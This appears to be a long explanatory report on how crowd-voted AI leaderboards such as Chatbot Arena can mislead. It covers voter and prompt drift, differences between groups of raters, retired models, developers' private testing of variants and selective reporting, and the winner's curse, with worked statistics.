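OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in this study than when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Arena's votes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences in the prompts, the participants or their incentives could be responsible. They had also told every model to keep its answers to 50 words, which may have removed an advantage that some models have on Arena.

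Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tried to separate the effect of the voter from the effect of the task statistically. They took 108,176 battles from Scale AI's users, sorted the voters into 12 professions and tested whether knowing the profession helped to predict the vote. Their test statistic would average 209 if profession made no difference. It was 393, and it fell to 305 when they also accounted for the prompt's topic, which removed about half of the excess over 209.

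With this many votes, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so it helps to convert the excess into win rates. It is roughly the sum, over all battles, of d² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the overall win rate and d is how far the win rate in the voter's profession differs from it. If p is close to 50%,

typical difference ≈ √(0.25 × excess / number of battles)

This gives 2.1 percentage points before accounting for topic and 1.5 points after. These figures are rough because the calculation treats every vote as independent, although many users voted more than once.

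The remaining 1.5 points may partly reflect differences in tasks, because Gu and colleagues used broad topics. Within health, for example, professionals were more likely to ask about surgery or severe psychiatric disorders, while other users asked more about sleep and exercise.

An average this small can also hide larger differences for particular models. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers gave all four Claude 4.5 models clearly higher scores than people in other professions did. A company choosing a coding assistant for engineers would therefore do better to use engineers' votes on coding than everyone's.

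People in the same profession can also rank models differently on different tasks. In *MedArena*, clinicians asked the questions and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet near the bottom. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients. Claude had the highest average, 4.02 out of 5, although only the lowest-rated model, Llama, differed significantly from the others. The physicians also rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

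The same doubt applies to HUMAINE's age differences, because participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things. Petrova and colleagues recorded the topic of each conversation, so it should be possible to compare age groups within a topic.

### Large gaps and small gaps

Groups of raters mostly agree about models that are far apart and often disagree about close ones. The correlation of 0.79 between Arena and the French site gives a rough estimate of how much distance matters. If the scores on both sites follow a bell curve, the French site ranks two of the 49 shared models in the same order as Arena with roughly the following probabilities.

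| Positions on Arena | Chance of the same order on the French site |
|---|---|
| 10th and 11th | 53% |
| 10th and 25th | 80% |
| 10th and 40th | 95% |

The scientists' votes show the same pattern when Zhao and colleagues divide them by discipline. Of 38 models, o3 ranked first or second in natural science, healthcare, the humanities and social sciences, and engineering. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick were among the bottom four in each. GPT-4.1, near the middle of the overall list, ranked 10th in the humanities and social sciences and 28th in natural science. Those 18 places correspond to a difference of 70 rating points, which changes the expected win rate in a close contest by about 10 percentage points.

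A large gap between two models in one group's ratings doesn't guarantee that another group will rank them in the same order. o3 leads GPT-4.1 by 133 points in the scientists' scores, but Scale AI's users preferred GPT-4.1. A company that picked o3 for everyday conversation because scientists liked it could have disappointed its users.

Profession typically shifts results by about two percentage points, which is as large as the leader's margin over the tenth model on Arena's text board in September. A different mix of professions could therefore plausibly reorder the top ten. GPT-4.1's result against o3 differed by 24 points between Scale AI's users and the scientists, but even a shift that large would not have put November's leader behind the small IBM model.

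## The same models judged by a changing crowd

Even on the same site, who votes, what they ask and how strictly they judge can also change from one month to the next. This change is called drift. In the Xbox poll, most of the apparent swing after the 2012 debate came from a change in who answered. Votes on AI models can drift for the same reason, or because the same voters become harder to please.

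*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for drift in a log of 1.8 million battles that Chatbot Arena's operators released in August 2024. It analysed the 1,260,967 votes cast since May 2023 on pairs in which neither model had changed. Some of these models were dated snapshots, which are versions that a company promises not to alter. Others had open weights, meaning the developer had published the model's parameters as a fixed file. The analysis excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to different versions at different times.

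### Stricter verdicts, same preferences

Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates. If they had counted "both are bad" votes across the whole site, the total would have depended on which models the site offered each month. Within a pair, the models' quality is constant, so a trend has to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site and the companies ran the models. The analysis gives each pair its own starting level and estimates one common trend, β:

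chance of a "both are bad" vote = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The trend was 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of these votes, it was 1.91 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

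The extra rejections replaced decisive votes (those that pick a winner), while the share of ties barely changed. The model with the higher Bradley–Terry score won about two-thirds of decisive votes. In 2024, that share changed by 0.00 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over that year's 7.4 months of data is −1.9 to +1.9 points.

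A voter can become stricter without changing which answer they prefer. Suppose a voter would give one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 4. If they accept anything above 5, they vote for the first. If they later expect at least a 7, they vote "both are bad", even though they still prefer the first. If voters had instead become careless, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have moved towards 50%.

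Across the whole site, voters' standards rose roughly as fast as the models improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Prompts, websites or people

Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise. If one of them fully explained it, the trend should disappear in the corresponding test.

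| Possible cause | Votes compared | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | All, adjusted for prompt language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 points |
| Different prompts | Easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
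| Changes to the website | Votes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 points |
| New voters | Repeat voters, each compared with themselves | 1.90 points |
| New voters | Repeat voters, each on the same pair of models | 2.30 points |

The rise appears in every test, though some tests are stronger than others. The log contains no prompts, only labels such as "code" or "complexity", so prompts could have become harder in ways the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to account for the entire rise. This assumes that prompts explain very little of the variation in votes. If they could explain up to 10% of it, the figure falls to 2.7 times.

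Prompts probably did contribute in the last week of the data. "Both are bad" votes jumped by almost 9 points around August 7, 2024, as daily traffic rose by nearly a third. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues found in *How Many User Prompts are New?* that many visitors that week asked how many r's are in "strawberry", which most models got wrong. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, and people often use such questions to test a new model. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

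Both new and existing voters seem to have become stricter. People who first voted a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair with their first vote. But the log records only voters' network addresses, which a household or a university may share, so some of the apparent change within a voter could be one person replacing another. The log also leaves out everyone who saw two answers and didn't vote. If dissatisfied users became more willing to reject both answers instead of leaving, rejections would rise even if nobody had become stricter.

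### A few people cast many of the votes

The most active 1% of network addresses accounted for 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs, with roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with an average of 2.5 for the other addresses. Frequent voters don't explain the drift, because the trend is still 1.65 points a month without them.

Frequent voters could still affect the ranking. By the two-group formula, they shift a win rate by (22% − 1%) × the difference between their preference and everyone else's. If they chose model A 10 percentage points more often than other voters did, A's win rate would be 2.1 percentage points higher than if every address counted equally. That is about 15 points on Arena's scale, the gap between first and tenth place on the text board in September 2026. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether frequent voters prefer different models.

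### Unchanged models as a reference

If voters become stricter towards all models at about the same rate, a site can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A site that tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 had got worse.

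For each model, they estimated the month-by-month rise in the rejection rate using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this rise from the model's own figures. For example, if rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15% to 25%, and rejections of all other pairs rose by 9 points, the 25% would be corrected to 16%. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

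This correction removes anything that affects all models equally, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that voters' standards caused the drift. It would also fail for a model whose tasks had changed, such as one that programmers had recently started using.

To compare scores over time, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes the score of one unchanged version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral, at 1114 and scores all other models relative to it. This gives the scale a fixed point but doesn't correct for changes in what users ask for. If users start asking for more code and Mixtral is poor at code, every model that is better at it will appear to have improved.

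### What the flat trend can hide

The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The cause is unclear because few people voted in those months and the site offered few models. Careless voting would have lowered the share in this way, narrowing the margins without reversing them.

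The flat trend in 2024 is also an average over many pairs. If model A's share of votes against model B fell from 54% to 48% while C's share against D rose from 54% to 60%, the average would stay at 54%, but voters would now prefer B to A. The test covered only pairs at least 20 points apart on Arena's scale, so it left out contests as close as those at the top of the leaderboard. Even a uniform change of 1.9 percentage points, which the confidence interval allows, equals about 13 points on that scale. The data also end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether voters' preferences have remained as stable since.

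Stricter voting can distort scores even if preferences don't change. In the site's early scoring code, a "both are bad" vote counted as half a win for each model. Suppose a new model wins two-thirds of its decisive votes against an older one. If 70% of all votes are decisive, its overall score is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 61.7%, giving it an 83-point lead. If only 56% are decisive, its score is 59.3% and its lead is 66 points. The decisive share fell by that much in about seven months in 2024.

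Two new models that voters preferred equally often to the older model could therefore end up 17 points apart because the site tested one seven months later. The error would be smaller if voters also compared the two directly, and it would disappear if the site scored only decisive votes. Arena may now have the opposite problem, because the battles it has added from ordinary chats since May 2026 produce only decisive votes, which widen the gaps between recently tested models.

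### How the prompts have changed

When tasks change, users' preferences can change as well as their strictness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site opened a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

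The two-group formula applies to tasks as well as people. If a model's win rate is 10 percentage points higher in English than in other languages, and the share of tasks in English falls by 19.6 points, its overall win rate falls by about 2 points, equivalent to about 14 points on Arena's scale.

Between April and July 2025, LMArena classed 37% of prompts as hard and 26% as coding, both much higher shares than in earlier data. Some of the rise in hard prompts may not be real, because LMArena had changed the language model that labels them. On LMArena's own test set, the new model identified 60% of the hard prompts and the old one 49%, with about the same proportion of false alarms. At these rates, the new model would label about 20% more prompts as hard even if users asked the same things.

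The website changed in May 2025 as well. After voting, users could continue the conversation with two new models, which were both given the winning answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model, so part of the change in scores came from the previous answer. Chen and colleagues checked whether website changes explained the rise in "both are bad" votes, but this one affected which model people preferred.

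A single popular model can also attract new kinds of request. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" drew so many people to Arena's site that requests to generate images appeared on a leaderboard for models that can only describe images. Arena filtered those requests out.

Prompts change outside Arena too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained copies of the same small model on prompts and answers from different periods. On prompts from the seventh period, a copy trained only on early data lost 53% of comparisons against one trained on data up to that point, and tied 15%. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the result isn't evidence of users' preferences. But it suggests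 that tasks can change enough within months to affect which of two similar models does better.

### Models that leave before the tasks change

Because sites retire models, the models in a ranking are not all compared on the same changing mix of prompts, so the ranking may not treat them alike. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows the site to retire a model when its maker has a newer version or when several companies offer something cheaper and better.

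Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. In one version all four models stayed, and in the other D retired halfway. A simpler case with the same win rates can be worked out by hand. Suppose the first half contains only Task 1, the second half contains only Task 2, and all pairs of active models meet equally often. The table counts a tie as half a win.

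| First model's win rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total if D stays | Total if D retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70% |

Since every pair counts equally, the Bradley–Terry order follows the average win rates. The order is A, B, D, C if D stays and B, A, C, D if D retires. Retiring D puts B first because B's frequent wins over D on Task 1 still count, while the two are never compared on Task 2, where B would usually lose. Retiring D also raised B and C and lowered A and D in Singh and colleagues' own simulation.

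Arena's reweighting doesn't help here, since the calculation already gives every pair the same weight. The weights correct for how often two models met but not for when. They can make the problem worse, because they give more weight to a retired model's few old votes. Removing D from the leaderboard wouldn't help either, because Arena still uses battles against delisted models, which it considers informative about the models still listed.

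Singh and colleagues treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one. That ranking is right for someone whose tasks are split evenly between Task 1 and Task 2. If users now ask only for Task 2, the valid ranking is A, D, B, C. The site's ranking would then be wrong even if D had stayed, because half of its votes come from Task 1.

The simulated win rates are extreme, with B falling from 90% to 20% against the same opponent. Chen and colleagues' flat trend suggests that win rates between typical pairs of models on Chatbot Arena changed far less in 2024, though smaller changes could still matter near the top of the leaderboard. LMArena disputed several of the audit's other findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but not this simulation. It also promised to mark retired models more clearly.

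A site could avoid the problem by scoring models only on recent votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated one model's scores this way, using only votes cast since the start of that month for Claude Fable 5 on four boards. It also labels some newly released models' scores "preliminary" because prompts and votes may change after the launch. But recent votes are fewer, and a retired model soon has none.

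### Comparisons through other models

Two models that were never on the site together can be compared only through shared opponents. If A leads X by 50 points and X leads B by 30, the formula puts A 80 points ahead of B.

Such chains make the ranking less precise. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the standard error of the gap between two evenly matched models after n votes is about 347 / √n points. With 1,000 direct votes, the standard error is about 11 points. If the same 1,000 votes are spread evenly over a chain of four comparisons, each link has a standard error of about 22 points, and the standard error for the whole chain is 22 × √4, or 44 points.

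When no chain connects two groups of models, the votes don't determine how far apart the groups are. Adding 100 points to every score in one group would leave the formula's fit to the votes unchanged. The votes also don't determine the gap if one group wins every battle against the other, because the fit keeps improving as the gap grows.

Singh and colleagues also simulated this, giving seven models true scores between 1000 and 1450. After 2,000 battles spread over all the pairs, the fitted order was correct. When they limited battles to certain pairs, the bottom four models came out in the wrong order. They show that retiring many models could break apart Chatbot Arena's real network of battles, but not that this had happened.

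In that simulation, voters and tasks never change, so more votes would correct the order as long as the network stayed connected. Drift in voters or tasks adds an error that more votes wouldn't remove. If A beat X on riddles in 2023 and X beat B on coding tasks in 2025, the 80-point gap may not describe how A and B compare on either kind of task. The interval around A's score doesn't include this error.

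### When satisfaction falls but the model hasn't changed

Approval of a model can fall, say from 80% to 74%, even though the model hasn't changed. On Chatbot Arena, the rate at which people rejected the same pairs of models rose by the equivalent of about 21 percentage points a year. That figure may not apply to thumbs-up buttons in an app, where raters know the product and see one answer at a time. But comparing an old model's approval rate from last winter with a new model's from this summer could easily favour the wrong model.

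The developer should first check that the model is unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or a new limit on answer length can also change what users see.

The developer could then send a small, random share of users to a second fixed model as a reference. If approval of the reference model falls from 78% to 72% over the same months, the cause is probably something the two models share, such as stricter users or harder requests. If it stays at 78%, the cause is more likely specific to the first model. To tell stricter users from harder requests, the developer could have new users rate saved answers to old prompts, so that only the judges change.

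Chen and colleagues advise reporting both the raw and corrected figures. The corrected figure is better for judging whether a product has deteriorated. But if users now expect more because competitors offer more, the raw fall from 80% to 74% reflects real dissatisfaction, and some of those users may leave.

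## Audits of private testing and selective reporting

Developers also influence the ranking by choosing which of their models get a public score. A company about to release a model usually has several candidate versions. On Arena it can enter them all under codenames, compare their scores, and release only the best. The public then sees one score without knowing how many others there were. This selective disclosure can raise a model's published score even if the voters and their prompts stay the same.

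Singh and colleagues tried to find out how common this was. Their audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and uses about two million battles, most of them from data that Arena's operators had published. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, whose own models were on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in unusually few battles. LMArena also had an interest in the outcome because its reputation depended on the ranking.

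### Twenty-seven codenames

The published data leave out battles with unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from universities.

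This method can misattribute a model because models sometimes name the wrong company. The three months also included Meta's launch, so the count of 27 is probably not typical. However, LMArena did not dispute this figure in its published reply, though it disputed several others.

Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were already testing several models privately in late 2024. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on the leaderboard on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini version took the lead a day later. Google is unlikely to have built a new model in a week, so it probably had several in testing.

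Singh and colleagues also accuse LMArena of offering private testing to a few favoured companies without announcing it. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, and say that Cohere entered them for their study and had never tested privately before.

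Developers could test several versions, and the site published scores only for those they released. Both sides agree on these facts, which matter most for the ranking.

### The luckiest of several equal variants

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of the same model. Their true scores are equal, but their measured scores differ by chance. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average be too high by

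lucky gain = m(N) × standard error

Here m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a 95% interval of ±11 points after 2,906 votes, which implies a standard error of 5.6 points (11 / 1.96). At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it tells a developer the score, the standard error would be about 9.6 points. Claude Fable 5, with 27,189 votes and an interval of ±5, had a standard error of about 2.6 points.

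| Identical copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | With 2,906 votes each | With 27,189 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 19 points | 11 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 13 points | 6 points |

Ten copies with 1,000 votes each would gain 15 points, the gap between first and tenth place on the text board that month.

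In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on LMArena without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point difference unremarkable. But it doesn't answer the complaint about selective reporting, because a developer could publish only the 1069. With standard errors this large, the higher of two identical copies' scores is about 6 points too high on average.

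LMArena's stronger argument is that fresh votes remove the error. It ran its own simulation and found that the best of 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank towards zero as more votes came in. The formula above gives 12 points, so the figure is plausible. Once a developer has chosen a variant, new voters judge it without knowing how it did before, and their votes are as likely to be too low as too high. If the site pools old and new votes,

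remaining gain = initial gain × votes before the choice / all votes

A lucky gain of 15 points from 1,000 votes falls to 5 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about half a point after 26,000. If the site drops the old votes, the gain disappears at once, but the interval around the score widens again. Luck therefore matters mostly in the first weeks after a launch, which is also when a developer is most likely to advertise the score.

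### The variant that suits Arena's voters

Fresh votes don't remove the gain from private testing if Arena's voters really prefer the chosen variant. This seems to explain much of the dispute over how large that gain is.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded how the highest score rose as the developer tested more of them. Their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended entirely on how much the simulated variants differed, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that testing identical variants produces a gain an order of magnitude smaller than the 100 points it attributes to the paper.

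The objection about the spread is fair. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from 10 variants requires 65. At 1,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 10 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences between the variants. LMArena simulated variants with no real differences and found a gain of 11 points, so the two simulations don't contradict each other.

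Developers' candidates do differ, because companies train them in different ways. In another live test, Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. But the paper describes these as the extremes of the scores, so luck may have widened the gap.

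Suppose the true scores of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of τ, and each measured score has a standard error of σ. The expected gain from publishing the best of N then has two parts:

real gain = m(N) × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

lucky gain = m(N) × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With ten variants, τ = 20 and σ = 9.6, the published score is 34 points above the variants' average. Six of those points are luck and will disappear with fresh votes, leaving a real advantage of 28 points.

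LMArena sees the real gain from private testing as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In a statement reported by The Decoder, its team called it "a positive thing" if this testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is right for users whose tastes and tasks resemble those of Arena's voters, because they get a better model and its higher rank is valid.

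For people other than Arena's voters, the gain depends on whether they would have chosen the same variant. Let r be the correlation between the variants' true scores among Arena's voters and those in the target population. If the scores are equally spread out in both groups, the target population gains r × 28 points.

Now suppose that the developer's average variant is 15 points behind a rival's model in both groups, and that the best of its ten variants is 13 points ahead on Arena. If r is 0.3, only 8 points of the gain from selection carry over, so the target population still prefers the rival by 7 points and the Arena ranking is wrong for these users. If r were above 0.54, the target population would prefer the chosen variant too.

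The value of r probably depends on how the variants differ. It may be fairly high if they differ mainly in formatting, because French voters and American clinicians also tended to choose answers with more bold text. It may be low if the winning variant is better at riddles that people ask only when they are testing a chatbot. A developer could estimate r by having people outside Arena judge the same ten variants. Outside researchers can't do this, because they don't know which variants belong to the same family or how each one scored.

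### Who gets the battles and the data

LMArena did not show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a smaller company. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users enjoy this more.

Extra battles don't in themselves raise a model's score, but they give its developer more data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the site sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data involving it. Testing private variants brings in still more data. Cohere received 5.9% of prompts with one variant in testing and 19.4% with three.

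Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%. LMArena objected that the audit put the share of open models at 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The figures differ because the lower one covers only fully open-source models and leaves out those with open weights alone, such as Meta's Llama. The published audit gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for other models with open weights, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

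A developer with a large share of one month's data has already seen some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month, because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates would have cut each month's prompts by a fifth on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

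### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues estimated how much such data could help by training three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training examples. Arena conversations made up 0% of the examples for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each copy then answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a set of difficult English questions that the site's operators selected from users' requests. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

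| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale if voters judged as GPT-4o did. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on ordinary models and may be weaker for a model trained on this kind of prompt, so the 200 points are only a rough guide to the gain with real voters.

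MMLU is also a poor way to find out whether the improvement is specific to Arena. It measures whether a model picks the right answer from a list, which has little to do with how much people like talking to it. Training on real conversations may have made the model a better chatbot for everyone. A more informative test would use prompts and judges from another group, such as users of the French government's arena or the scientists on SciArena. If the win rate doubled there too, the higher rank would be valid for those users, but if it barely moved, the improvement would be specific to Arena's voters.

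The experiment doesn't show that any company trained on Arena's data, but Arena says it shares conversations with developers to help them improve their models. If all developers had equal access, this might make every model better suited to Arena's users without changing the rankings much. Unequal access favours the companies whose models already have the most battles.

### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant it tests, to limit each developer to perhaps three variants in testing at once, and to list the models it retires. LMArena promised clearer rules and a warning label for some scores, but did not agree to publish every score.

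| Practice | At the time of the audit | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variants a developer may test | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Scores of variants that are never released | Private | Private |
| First public score of a privately tested model | Listed after 2,000 votes, counting those from before release | "Preliminary" until it has enough votes from after release |
| Retired models | Incomplete public list | Public list |
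| Chance of appearing in a battle | Higher for leading models | Usually equal, with adjustments |

LMArena at first promised the warning label only for models whose developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and said it would remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model that was tested anonymously, but it requires only "enough" fresh votes before the label is removed and doesn't specify whether the old votes still count afterwards. If they do, a model with 1,000 votes before its release would keep a third of its lucky gain after 2,000 fresh ones.

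Arena now requires every battle to include at least one public model, and at least a fifth of battles to include two. A developer can list a model shortly before release if it confirms in writing that it will release the same version. Arena removes the model if the versions differ, as they did with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

A developer can't stop a test of a public model, but it can withdraw an unreleased one at any time. Arena presents private testing as a more open version of the internal testing companies already do, because users can try the candidates and influence which one the company chooses, though users still can't see the losing candidates' scores.

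Outsiders may also have less data to check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. Under the current policy, it promises to publish only a fraction of the site's data, though it says this is enough for anyone to audit the leaderboard.

The "preliminary" label deals reasonably well with luck, but not with variants that suit Arena's voters better than other people.

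### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider who doesn't know how many variants a company tested can still ask how many it would take to make its lead unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, developed a way to calculate this. They divide the published lead by its standard error to get z. Then they suppose that the company tested k variants, none of them better than the rival's model, and calculate the chance that the best would still lead by at least z:

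chance = E[1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

Here r is the correlation between the variants' leads, H is the luck they all share, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and E is the average over H. If the chance is 5% or less, the lead is convincing even after k attempts.

Without hidden variants, a lead has to be at least 1.64 standard errors. If the company picked the best of 27 variants, the number found for Meta, the threshold rises to between 2.3 and 2.8 in Yang and Chen's main examples. The threshold is lower when the variants are more alike. Near-identical models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so testing more of them adds few new chances of a lucky score.

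Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on fixed questions. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers, the lead was too small to be convincing even without any hidden variants. The top model's lead was 2.61 standard errors. If its variants' scores had a correlation of 0.56, this lead would remain convincing after up to 17 attempts, or only 8 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Nobody knows how many variants its developer tested, or how alike they were.

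The method is mainly used on fixed questions, but Yang and Chen also tried it on 135,632 public Arena battles. The scores of models from the same company were almost uncorrelated (−0.05 to −0.02), because each model has its own battles and luck in one model's votes is almost unrelated to luck in another's. The first-placed model was 2.47 standard errors ahead of the second, a different version from the same company. That lead would be convincing for a single attempt but not for the best of 27. A gap further down the ranking was 3.9 standard errors and passed every test.

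If two models each have about 2,900 votes and their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 8 points. A 13-point lead would be convincing for a model entered once, but the best of 27 variants would need a lead of about 22 points. Private testing could therefore explain many of the gaps among Arena's top ten, but not gaps of 100 points or more.

Yang and Chen's method assumes that the developer chose its variants before seeing any scores. The guarantee does not cover a developer that looks at the votes, trains another version and tests again.

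### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even if every developer enters only one model. Several models are usually about equally good, so the one in first place is likely to have been lucky. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the error by repeatedly re-creating the leaderboard. From the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 models on them, and recorded how far the winner's score on that draw exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to match the full 500 tasks. They used fewer tasks in each draw so that chance would outweigh the small observed gaps between close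 competitors and each of them would sometimes win.

The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop exceeds 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and was largest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

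None of the 14 benchmarks uses votes from the public, and the correction doesn't cover selective reporting. For a leaderboard like Arena's, the analyst would have to resample votes instead of tasks. In September 2026, the intervals of five other models in the top ten overlapped with the leader's. If all six were equally good and had as many votes as the leader, the formula for lucky gains gives a rough estimate of how much the highest score would be inflated, about 3 points on average. That is less than half a percentage point of win rate, but more than the 2 points that separated first place from second.

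New models are especially likely to benefit from selective reporting because their scores are less precise. Among equally good models, one with an interval of ±11 is more likely to rank at the top than one with an interval of ±5, and also more likely to rank at the bottom. A developer that tests privately can keep testing variants until one ranks at the top.

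## Experiments that remove, add or falsify votes

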